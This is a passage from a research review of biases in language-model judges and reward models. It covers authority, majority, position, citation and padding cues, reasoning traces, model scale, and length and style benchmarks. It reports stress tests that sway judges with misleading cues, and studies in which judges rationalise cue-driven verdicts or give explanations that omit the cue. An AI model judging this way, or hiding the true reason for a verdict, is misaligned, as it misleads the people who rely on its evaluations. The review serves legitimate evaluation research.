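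Changes of this size are hard to interpret because the accuracy on unaltered questions varies so much from test to test. R1 answered 76% of the chemistry questions correctly before the majority claim and 91% before the authority claim. R1-70B's accuracy in psychology was 75% before the majority claim but 9% in the position test. The 9% is about what guessing among ten options would give, and it looks like the result of a fault in the experiment. In the majority test, both reasoning models have the same figures for history as for psychology, probably because of a copying error.

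Authority claims had larger effects on factual questions. When the prompt included a claim that a Harvard professor had endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy changed by the following number of points.

| Subject | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −27 | −3 | −12 | −19 | −10 |
| Chemistry | −31 | −13 | −20 | −2 | −15 |
| History | −18 | −17 | −17 | −32 | +1 |
| Psychology | −12 | −12 | −6 | −26 | −2 |

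R1 did much better than V3 in maths and chemistry, where a judge can often check an answer by calculation. The two lost about the same amount in history and psychology, where a judge must rely more on recall. R1-70B did worse than Llama in every subject except chemistry. I put more weight on the comparison between R1 and V3 because of the problem with R1-70B's psychology results, but even that comparison supports a benefit from reasoning only for questions that the judge can work through.

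V3 may also be an unusually weak baseline for this cue. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested several judges on factual questions with misleading cues, and V3's accuracy of 50.5% under the authority cue was the lowest of any judge under any cue. The highest was 97.0%, for Kimi-K2.5 with irrelevant information in the prompt.

On the preference datasets, fake citations had almost the opposite effect. Adding one to the worse response raised R1's accuracy on Emerton-DPO from 68% to 81% and GPT-4o's from 66% to 80%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation prompts the model to check the answer more carefully. A simpler explanation is that the judges mark down responses with dubious citations, as typed decision models do. Adding the citation to the better response would distinguish these explanations.

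Wang and colleagues infer from these results that reasoning models trust authority more on factual questions than on matters of preference. However, the difference may come from the wording of the appeal to authority, which also changed between the two tests. In their examples, the preference test adds a book reference to a response, while in the factual test a named professor states the answer outright.

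### Later options and "superficial reflection bias"

To measure position bias, Wang and colleagues placed the better response first in one run and second in another. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each judge was when the better response came second than when it came first. A positive number means the judge favours the second response.

| Preference dataset | V3 | R1 | R1-70B | GPT-4o |
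|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | +54 | +25 | +11 | −14 |
| Orca-DPO | +32 | +11 | −5 | −4 |
| Py-DPO | +32 | +3 | +5 | −6 |
| Truthy-DPO | +20 | +5 | +9 | +7 |

Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models consistently favour later options. R1 does, but V3, a non-reasoning model, favours them more on all four datasets, with an average difference of 34.5 points compared with 11 for R1. On Emerton-DPO, distillation reversed the bias and made it smaller, from 25 points in favour of the first response for Llama 3.3 to 11 points in favour of the second for R1-70B.

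Their explanation is that reasoning models learn from texts in which long deliberation leads to a final answer, so a model might treat an earlier option as a step in the reasoning and a later one as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. They report that the phrase increased the preference for the later response and call the effect **superficial reflection bias**.

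V3 showed a similar pattern in this test, although it does not produce an extended chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training data shared by DeepSeek's models. That is possible, but the bias would then come from one developer's data and not from reasoning before a verdict. Wang and colleagues plotted the results only for DeepSeek-family models. V3's answers to the ten-option questions also don't fit the explanation well. It did better in all four subjects when the correct option came first than when it came last, by 12 points in maths and 20 in chemistry.

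Zhou and colleagues also test for superficial reflection bias in JudgeBiasBench, using the same phrase. Reasoning models don't lose more correct verdicts on this test than other judges do, which suggests that the bias isn't a particular weakness of reasoning models.

| Judge | Correct verdicts lost (%) |
|---|---|
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 11.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 13.5 |
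| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.7 |

R1's rate for the phrase is close to its average of 11.8% over all twelve cues, and without repeating the original prompts, we can't rule out that some of it is chance. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without extended reasoning, reacted by far the most strongly. The phrase can evidently sway a judge, but Zhou and colleagues' results do not support the idea that reasoning makes a judge vulnerable to it. They did not test V3, so its similar pattern remains unconfirmed.

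Wang and colleagues also tested irrelevant remarks such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend". When the remark named the better response, V3 lost 30 points on Emerton-DPO and 20 on Orca-DPO, while R1 lost 12 and 6. In this test, the results are consistent with their conclusion that reasoning models are more robust.

### Warnings and examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues also tried to counter bias with three additions to the prompt: a warning that described the four biases in the study, a general instruction to reflect on possible bias, and five worked examples in which the cue was misleading. The table gives percentage accuracy on Truthy-DPO, first without a majority claim and then with one.

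| Judge | No claim | Claim | Claim and warning | Claim and self-reflection | Claim and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 61 | 72 | 63 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 | 68 | 40 | 66 | 61 | 80 |
| V3 | 62 | 43 | 72 | 43 | 73 |
| R1-70B | 62 | 42 | 54 | 59 | 64 |
| R1 | 63 | 50 | 68 | 57 | 75 |

With the warning, V3 reached 72%, compared with 50% for R1 without it. For this cue, adding a paragraph of instructions to a non-reasoning judge's prompt helped more than switching to a reasoning model.

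The warning worked less well on chemistry questions with a majority claim, where it lowered Llama's accuracy by 12 points and GPT-4o's by 4. On Truthy-DPO, GPT-4o, V3 and R1 did better with the claim and the warning than with no claim, and all five judges did better with the claim and the examples. They had probably learned to go against the majority, which works when every claim in the test is false but would cause mistakes when the majority is right.

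The figures are too mixed to support Wang and colleagues' description of self-reflection as particularly effective for reasoning models. For authority claims in chemistry, the self-reflection instruction raised accuracy by 22 points for R1-70B and 9 for R1, which are reasoning models, but by 28 for Llama and 14 for V3, which are not.

### What reasoning traces and explanations reveal

R1 writes out its reasoning, so readers can look for the point where a cue enters it. Wang and colleagues give condensed traces for three cases where the judge chose the wrong answer.

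The first question asks what a character named Corelli has a passion for. Both responses answer music and romance, and one adds that this is evident from the context. In its trace, the judge first writes that the two contain the same facts. It then treats the 90% majority claim as a sign that it has missed something, finds that the favoured response offers more context and support, and chooses it. This final reason sounds like an assessment of quality, but the judge gives it only after considering the majority claim. This is an example of **rationalisation**, in which a judge finds a respectable reason for the verdict that a cue suggests.

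In the second case, a history question about the emancipation of the Russian serfs, the trace lists evidence against the option that a professor has supposedly endorsed. It then expresses doubt but selects that option anyway, openly giving the professor's standing as the reason. In the third case, a question about the location of a pear in a short story, R1 identifies the remark about hiking as unrelated, then raises the possibility that the prompt contains a mistake and loses track of the question.

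These cases illustrate how a cue can affect a verdict through the judge's reasoning, but not how often this happens. The Corelli trace also does not prove that the claim made R1 change its criterion, since the two responses were nearly equivalent and R1 might have preferred the one with more context anyway. Comparing traces for many pairs, each judged with and without the claim, would settle whether the claim causes the change.

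All three traces mention the cue, which would help someone checking for bias. Short explanations after a verdict appear to be much less informative. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached labels to responses and asked GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash to choose one and then briefly explain why. On a set of explanatory answers from Reddit, GPT-4o chose the first response 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. None of the explanations in any condition mentioned a label. The models cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

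The experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues shows that a cue's absence from a judge's explanation is poor evidence that the cue had no effect. A longer trace could omit a cue in the same way. The experiment does not test whether reasoning reduces bias, because the judges gave their reasons after choosing, too late to influence the choice.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether structured reasoning affects judges' biases. Five judges, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so the right verdict was a tie. The researchers then padded one summary or made it sound more confident, and measured how much more often the judges chose it.

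| Procedure | Rise after padding (points) | Rise after confident rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict with a brief explanation | 4 to 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Assessment by four criteria | 9 to 14 | 8 to 14 |
| Evidence first, then scores, then verdict | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made them slightly more susceptible. Their explanations also moved further towards the cue. After padding, 48% to 70% of the explanations matched it, compared with 30% to 55% for direct verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues think that criteria give the judge more ways to justify a preference, such as treating redundant text as a sign of completeness.

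The result is weak evidence against reasoning before a verdict. The description of the criteria procedure puts notes and scores first, but the printed prompt places the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may have done little reasoning before choosing. Tapwal and colleagues also give no confidence intervals, and the ranges for the first two procedures overlap.

In the most robust procedure, the judge first writes notes with quotations from the texts. It then assigns scores from those notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict. This prevents the judge from revising its evidence to suit a preference. It also leads to many ties, which made up 82% to 94% of verdicts when no cue was present. Ties were correct for these near-identical summaries, but a judge that calls most close comparisons a tie will also look robust. A test on pairs with a small but real difference in quality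 would show whether the judge can still pick the better one.

### Longer reasoning and judges trained to reason

Switching reasoning on or off does not show whether longer reasoning would help further. Jayarao and colleagues' results for smaller models suggest that length alone cannot make up for limited ability. On maths and code, Qwen3-0.6B used 4.3 times as much computation with reasoning as without it and reached 70% accuracy, while Qwen3-4B used 2.5 times as much and reached 96%. On Chat Hard, reasoning raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy only from 44.5% to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

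These are differences in accuracy between models and tasks. To measure how reasoning effort affects bias, an evaluator would have to test one judge at several limits on reasoning length and, at each limit, subtract the verdict changes that occur by chance. The subtraction is important because longer reasoning could make verdicts steadier without making the judge less responsive to a cue.

Most of the reasoning judges above learned to reason by solving problems, such as maths questions with known answers. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason about its verdicts, rewarding it for correct choices. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) observes that work on such judges reports only overall accuracy and leaves open how susceptible they are to bias. The same is true of work on judges that use tools or run code to check a response.

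Zhou and colleagues trained a generative judge from Qwen2.5-7B, and it became less biased mainly through reinforcement learning. The judge gained both practice at reasoning and a large set of labelled preferences, so it is unclear which made it more robust. Training the same model on the same preferences to output only a letter would separate their effects.

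## How biases change with model size and generation

In studies of judges, "scale" can mean the number of parameters within one family, such as the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. It can also mean general capability, which differs between families even at the same size, or a later release date. Developers of commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, and a newer judge usually differs from an older one in both capability and training data, so most comparisons between generations can't show which of these changed a bias.

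### Early tests of stronger judges

In 2023, more capable judges seemed less susceptible to padding. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the lists they contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was also the most consistent when two similar answers swapped places, but it kept its verdict only 65% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Claude-v1.

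A year later, the CALM tests produced more mixed results. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts for three judges, calculated from the robustness and consistency rates that Ye and colleagues published.

| Cue | ChatGPT | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 34.0 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Fake citation | 24.4 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Majority claim | 21.8 | 21.8 | 30.5 |
| Emotional tone | 19.4 | 33.7 | 33.9 |

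The two stronger judges were much less sensitive than ChatGPT to order and citations, but they were no less sensitive to majority claims and were more sensitive to tone. Ye and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the most advanced model is the most reliable judge.

### Judges of 2024 and 2026

Lukassen and colleagues tested two judges from the CALM study, GPT-3.5 Turbo (called "ChatGPT" in the table above) and GPT-4o, and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. This table gives the excess per 100 verdicts, except for broken reasoning, where it gives the share of flaws overlooked.

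| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Majority claim | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Model names | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding on worse response | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding on better response | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Citation on worse response | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Citation on better response | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
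| Broken reasoning | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 |
| Mean of all twelve tests | 14.0 | 8.7 | 8.6 to 11.3 |

The effect of order has almost disappeared. Extended reasoning can't fully explain this, because Sonnet, Haiku and Qwen had an excess of only 3 to 6 with reasoning switched off. Writing a short explanation before the verdict doesn't explain the difference either, because all seven judges did so.

The 2026 judges' mean bias across all the tests is no lower than GPT-4o's. This result depends on two tests that Lukassen and colleagues added to CALM, which add padding or a citation to the better response. Without those tests, GPT-4o's mean is still 8.7, while the 2026 judges' means range from 6.4 to 8.8 and four of the five are below GPT-4o's. These means are recalculated from rounded figures. The change in which cues bias the judges is clearer than any change in their overall bias.

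Some cues also changed direction. The next table shows how many percentage points each cue added to or subtracted from a response's share of verdicts.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding on worse response | +13 | +2 | −4 to −1 |
| Padding on better response | +9 | −4 | −19 to −10 |
| Citation on worse response | +12 | −13 | −36 to −14 |
| Citation on better response | +6 | −14 | −39 to −32 |
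| Emotional tone on better response | −16 | −61 | −77 to −55 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding and citations, while the 2026 judges penalize both. GPT-4o already penalized citations, so the reversal on citations began before 2026. The citation penalty raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 59% on the original pairs to 94% when the worse response had a citation, and lowered it to 27% when the better one did.

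GPT-3.5 Turbo's weaker reaction to tone and citations may reflect a general insensitivity to what responses contain rather than a strength. It overlooked broken reasoning in 35 of 100 cases, compared with one for GPT-4o, and chose the better response in only 56% of the preference pairs.

The comparison includes only two older judges, both from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about 2024 models in general. Lukassen and colleagues also don't know the size or training data of most of the models, so they don't attribute the differences to either factor.

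### Bias or sound judgment

Marking down padding is often reasonable, because these rewrites were supposed to add redundant phrases and no new information. In one example, a clear solution to a question about the price of a pen becomes a paragraph that announces each step twice. The competing response reaches the same answer in slang. The original solution was better mainly because it was clearer, and padding removes part of that advantage. However, the judges were prompted to ignore length, and the padded solution still presents its steps in a sensible order. Human ratings of the padded pairs would show how many of the changed verdicts are mistakes.

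Penalising length in general would be a more serious problem, because some questions need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods of weakening the link between length and reward. Both methods lowered agreement with human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. The CALM rewrites test only redundant length, so they don't show whether the 2026 judges also penalise responses that are long because they are thorough.

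It is harder to tell whether the penalty for **invented citations** is a bias, because a judge that recognises a fabricated source has found a real flaw. Some of the citations are absurd, such as a quotation in which Nelson Mandela comments on the last step of a bird leaving its nest. But implausibility does not seem to be the main reason for the penalty, since ordinary-looking book references did about as much damage as invented quotations. With the citation on the better response, the median 2026 judge kept 60% of its verdicts for books, 59% for quotations and 69% for web addresses. The judges may recognise all three as inventions, or they may mark down any reference that adds nothing to the answer. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations can settle whether the penalty is a bias.

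### Other recent studies of length, order and self-preference

Many judges still prefer longer responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared original responses with expanded versions and found that the preference depends on the model family. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama preferred the longer version, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude preferred the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), every judge favoured the longer response when its own scores for the two were nearly tied, at rates from 55% for Qwen judges to 81% for Gemma4-E4B. Those responses differed naturally in length, so the longer one may have contained more useful information.

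Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts. They found almost no relationship between response length and the judges' verdicts, with every correlation below 0.011. This is limited evidence of robustness, because people often prefer the longer of two responses, and even an unbiased judge that agreed with them should show some correlation. A judge's preference for longer responses on some questions could also cancel out a preference for shorter ones on others. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single prompt and a single measure of length.

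**Order** still affects many judges in use. The three judges with full data in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* chose the first response 61% to 66% of the time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that judges kept only 64.8% of their verdicts on average when the order of the responses was swapped. The preference for the first response was strongest in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Lukassen and colleagues' finding that order effects nearly disappeared may therefore apply only to capable recent models.

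**Self-preference** has not clearly faded either. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, though they had too little data to call this a bias. The largest effect in *PRIMEAPE* came from a newer model, GPT-5, which favoured GPT-4's responses by 11 points. Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own responses.

### Larger and smaller models from one developer

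Norman and colleagues tested several pairs of larger and smaller models from the same developer. They showed the models every pair of responses in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the response shown first. A value of 0.125 means one position won 62.5% of the time. They also measured agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

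| Larger / smaller model | Position bias | Agreement on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Flash | 0.002 / 0.125 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 0.004 / 0.015 | 0.88 / 0.78 |
| GPT-4o / GPT-4o-mini | 0.045 / 0.047 | 0.31 / 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 / GPT-4.1-mini | 0.053 / 0.050 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 0.083 / 0.013 | 0.61 / 0.37 |

The effect of model size on position bias differed between these pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as accurate as Pro but far more biased toward one position. GPT-5.4 was much more accurate than its mini version but also more biased. Position bias also rose across OpenAI's three larger models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, even though their agreement with the labels doubled.

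Across all developers, the eight judges released in 2026 had an average position bias of 0.029, compared with 0.062 for the thirteen older ones. Two older judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, account for about half of this gap. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so several newer judges might do better in normal use.

If a judge favours the first response on some pairs and the second on equally many others, this measure gives it a position bias of zero, even though swapping the order changes many of its verdicts. Counting those changes shows a clearer role for capability, at least on hard questions. Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its verdicts after a swap on MT-Bench but 25.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, the rate fell by about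 40% from MT-Bench to JudgeBench. The rate seems to depend on how difficult the questions are for the particular judge.

Lukassen and colleagues tested two Claude models on more cues. Haiku 5.5, the smaller model, was less accurate than Sonnet 5.5 on the preference pairs (72% against 80%) and less consistent when given the same prompt twice (90.7% against 96.4%). But it was barely more biased, with a mean excess of 9.7 against 9.3.

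The typed decision models Clef and Clef Flash differ more. Clef Flash, the cheaper one, rewarded padding and was hardly affected by citations, while Clef penalized both. Clef Flash also missed four times as many broken arguments as Clef. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the judges of 2026 differ in similar ways. Since both Clef models are new, this similarity suggests that capability contributed to the reversal. However, small size alone does not produce the older pattern, because Kev-4B, with 4 billion parameters, also penalized padding and citations.

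### The minimum capability for judging

Language models below a certain capability are too inaccurate to serve as judges. Jayarao and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on RewardBench, showing each pair of responses in both orders. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first without reasoning and then with it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Parameters | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
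| 0.6 billion | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

The minimum usable model size depends on the task and on whether the judge reasons. The smallest model was usable for easy chat comparisons but no better than guessing on Chat Hard and Safety. On Chat Hard, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 60% with reasoning but at most 52% without it, even with worked examples in the prompt. Adding worked examples, a rubric or a reference answer to the prompt did little for the smallest model on Chat Hard, where it stayed below 49%, although seven worked examples raised its Safety score to 58%.

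Jayarao and colleagues measured bias only in the 4-billion model, so their results do not show how bias changes below the minimum. Bias measurements for smaller models would also be hard to interpret. A judge that always chose the first response would be 50% accurate if every pair appeared in both orders. It would also be perfectly consistent and have no excess for tone, padding or citations, because none of these could change its verdict. Only swapping the order of the responses would reveal the problem. Among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B came closest to this behavior. It gave nearly identical verdicts when a prompt was repeated (reliability 0.992), but it had the strongest position bias and the third-lowest agreement with the labels on JudgeBench.

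## Benchmarks of length, style and rephrased prompts

Many benchmarks collect responses that already differ in length or style, rather than adding a cue to them. They mark the better responses and count how often each judge agrees. The results show how accurate a judge is on ordinary text and which types of judge do worse on long responses or particular tasks. They can't show that length caused a wrong verdict, because long and short responses also differ in content and quality.

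In the question-answering part of *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), the better responses average 1,463 tokens and the worse ones 1,013. Huang and colleagues argue that this needn't be a bias, because detail is valuable in a long answer. That is reasonable, but a judge that simply preferred longer answers would benefit too. The better responses also come largely from commercial models and the worse ones mostly from smaller models, so a judge could do well by recognising a strong model's style.

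### Judging long responses

Long-form RewardBench covers five tasks. For four of them, GPT-4o scored the responses against criteria it had written for each instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that one response was better than three others. A judge gets credit only if it prefers that response to all three. In the fifth task, maths, the judge compares a correct solution with an incorrect one. Scalar models score each response separately, while the generative judges in the main results choose from all the responses at once.

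The table gives average lengths in tokens and the mean accuracy, calculated from individual scores, of the 16 scalar and 6 generative judges in the published ranking.

| Task | Better / worse response (tokens) | Scalar (%) | Generative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 / 1,013 | 61.1 | 55.6 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 995 / 640 | 71.2 | 66.5 |
| Chat | 2,286 / 1,719 | 72.2 | 71.8 |
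| Writing | 2,779 / 2,090 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Maths | 6,182 / 5,878 | 70.3 | 77.6 |
| Overall score | 3,208 / 2,741 | 70.2 | 70.3 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar models do better overall than generative judges, but the two averages are almost identical. The scalar models are much smaller, and one with 3 billion parameters came first. The scalar models lead most clearly in the two tasks where the better response is longer by the largest proportion, and they trail in maths, where the lengths are nearly equal. This pattern could arise because scalar models have a stronger preference for length, or because generative judges can work through a maths problem. Huang and colleagues give the second explanation for the maths results.

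The judging format also affects accuracy. When five of the generative judges scored each response alone instead of selecting one, their mean accuracy fell from 69.5% to 40.2%. They often gave several responses the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Some fine-tuned judges failed to produce a usable answer. Selene failed in 71% of cases when scoring and 8% when selecting. These failures lower a judge's accuracy without involving any surface cue.

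### An error at different positions

Huang and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. Gemini 2.5 answered 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers inserted a false or harmful statement to make the worse version of each pair, and a similar but correct or harmless statement in the same place to make the better one. They varied the statement's position, using more positions in longer responses, and produced 7,200 pairs. Because both versions are about the same length, the test measures whether length makes an error harder to detect, not whether a judge prefers longer responses.

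GPT-4o was most accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as length increased. It missed more errors in the middle of a response than near the beginning or end, a pattern called "lost in the middle". Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar model, was less affected by length but was more accurate when the error was near the end. Huang and colleagues describe these relationships without giving correlation coefficients.

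They suggest that scalar models learn to focus on later text because the two sides of a training pair share an instruction and differ only after it. This explains why the models would focus on the response better than it explains why they would focus on its final part. Another possible reason is that the scalar head uses only the hidden representation after the last token, which may reflect recent text more strongly. The test included only one model of each type, which is too few to establish whether all scalar or generative judges behave this way.

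A separate experiment by Huang and colleagues gives better evidence about scalar and generative judges. They divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained both kinds of judge on each group. The scalar models performed about equally well regardless of the group used for training, while the generative ones tended to do better after training on longer responses. The base model also mattered, since generative judges built from Qwen did much better than those built from Llama.

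### Judging whole solutions or separate steps

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a generative judge can handle long solutions well if it judges them as a whole. They compared **outcome reward models**, which give one score to a whole solution, with **process reward models**, which score each step and combine the results. They built a scalar and a generative version of each from the same base model, and trained all four to predict correctness instead of human preference.

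Each judge chose the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to exam questions in 14 subject areas, including law, health and physics.

| Way of choosing | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Generative, whole solution | 70.0 |
| Scalar, step by step | 65.6 |
| Scalar, whole solution | 65.4 |
| Generative, step by step | 64.3 |
| Most common answer | 57.2 |

The whole-solution generative judge checks the solution in writing and then answers whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over ten checks. The stepwise version marks steps in order as correct or incorrect and stops at the first one it marks incorrect.

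Stopping early is a problem because a solution can recover from a mistake. In ProcessBench, a set of human-labelled maths solutions, 15.3% of the solutions contain an incorrect step but reach the right answer. Both stepwise judges did particularly badly on these solutions, and larger versions did worse than smaller ones.

Errors also accumulate. If a stepwise judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently each time, it accepts a correct five-step solution with a probability of 0.98^5, or 0.90. For 30 steps, the probability is only 0.55. Lee and colleagues prove a more general result about Δ, the logarithm of the judge's probability that a solution is correct minus the logarithm of the true probability. For a solution with T steps:

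scalar, step by step: E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) T

generative, step by step: E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² + τ² − 2kρ) T

Here σ² is a lower bound on the average variance of the per-step error, and τ² is the extra variance from sampling a written check. The term 2kρ allows errors up to k steps apart to partly offset each other, and ρ limits how much. The error of whole-solution judges has an upper bound that doesn't depend on T. However, Lee and colleagues get that bound by assuming that these judges' variance doesn't grow with length, so the theorem assumes much of the difference it is meant to explain.

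Their measurements are more convincing. The stepwise generative judge's gain over choosing the most common answer tended to be smaller in subjects whose solutions had more steps (a correlation of −0.61), while the whole-solution generative judge's gain tended to be larger in those subjects (0.40).

Training data may also be a cause. Lee and colleagues trained the generative judges on checks written by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and kept only the checks that agreed with the labels. A stepwise check had to match another language model's labels on every step up to the first error. Few checks of long solutions passed, so the stepwise judge learned mainly from shorter solutions. Its gains were smallest in subjects where the training and test solutions differed most in length. But relabelling the steps and relaxing the filter neither fixed this mismatch nor improved accuracy, so the explanation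 remains unconfirmed.

The ranking was different in maths, where the training labels came from people. Both generative judges beat both scalar ones, and the stepwise scalar model beat the whole-solution one.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends stepwise generative judges for unfamiliar domains. The results of Lee and colleagues support using a generative judge, since training on a single subject hurt the scalar models much more, but they don't support stepwise scoring. The winning judge led the scalar models by nearly 5 points, but that lead reflects its training on a stronger model's written checks and over 100 times as much time per solution, as well as its output format.

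### Requests for a particular style

Style matters legitimately when a user asks for it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether judges can follow such requests. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, varying formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise definition for legal documents, while another requests an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of every prompt, which makes 12 prompts per task. They used three metrics:

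- **Pairwise accuracy**: how often the suitable response scores higher than an unsuitable one.
- **Best-of-N accuracy**: how often it scores higher than all three unsuitable ones.
- **Ranking consistency**: how often the judge ranks all four responses in the same order under all three wordings.

Each response is the right choice for one of the four prompts, so a fixed preference for some style cannot raise accuracy. High consistency means little unless accuracy is also high, because a judge that always ranked longer responses higher would have 100% consistency but only 50% pairwise accuracy and 25% best-of-N accuracy.

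Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations: 8 scalar models, 14 combinations of a generative model and a scoring method, and 2 implicit reward models. The table gives selected results in per cent.

| Judge | Scoring method | Pairwise | Best-of-N | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
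| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of "YES" | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ranks all four | 58.2 | 36.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Score from 1 to 10 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Score from 1 to 10 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

The best scalar model matched the accuracy of a generative model almost 30 times its size and was far more consistent. The two large generative models were more accurate when they ranked all four responses but more consistent when they scored each response alone. Seven of the eight scalar models had a consistency between 49% and 60%, and the other was below 1%. The generative configurations ranged from 0.2% to 60%.

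Much of this trade-off comes from the scoring method. Qwen2.5-7B's pairwise accuracy was 66.8% when its score was the probability of "YES" but only 43.8% when it wrote a whole number from 1 to 10. Accuracy can fall below 50% because ties count as errors. The low consistency of full rankings also has several possible causes. Zhou and Li shuffled the responses before presenting them, so the order may have changed along with the wording. They also don't report how often a ranking changes when the same prompt is repeated, and a swap between third and fourth place counts as a failure.

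Writing tasks separated generative judges from scalar models most clearly. Thirteen of the 14 generative configurations had lower pairwise accuracy on writing than on reasoning, while six of the eight scalar models had higher accuracy on writing. Zhou and Li suggest that long texts distract generative judges, since writing responses average 1,454 tokens, about twice the length of chat responses. But writing also differs from reasoning in other ways, so length may not explain the gap.

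*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also found that specialised training can make verdicts more stable. Models judged whether a robot had succeeded at a task. When researchers paraphrased the instruction, two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout, switched their verdicts between success and failure on more than half of the trajectories in one test. Dedicated reward models were much more stable.

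### Style against correctness

RM-Bench comes closer to isolating style. It has a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, each written in three styles: plain, longer, and longer with Markdown formatting. This gives nine pairings, which the benchmark groups by difficulty (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). In the "easy" pairings, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" ones the incorrect response does. In the rest, both have the same style.

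The gap between easy and hard accuracy shows how much style sways a judge. Overall accuracy doesn't show this gap, because a judge that scores 70% in every group has the same average as one that scores 95%, 70% and 45% from easiest to hardest, although only the second is biased towards elaborate responses.

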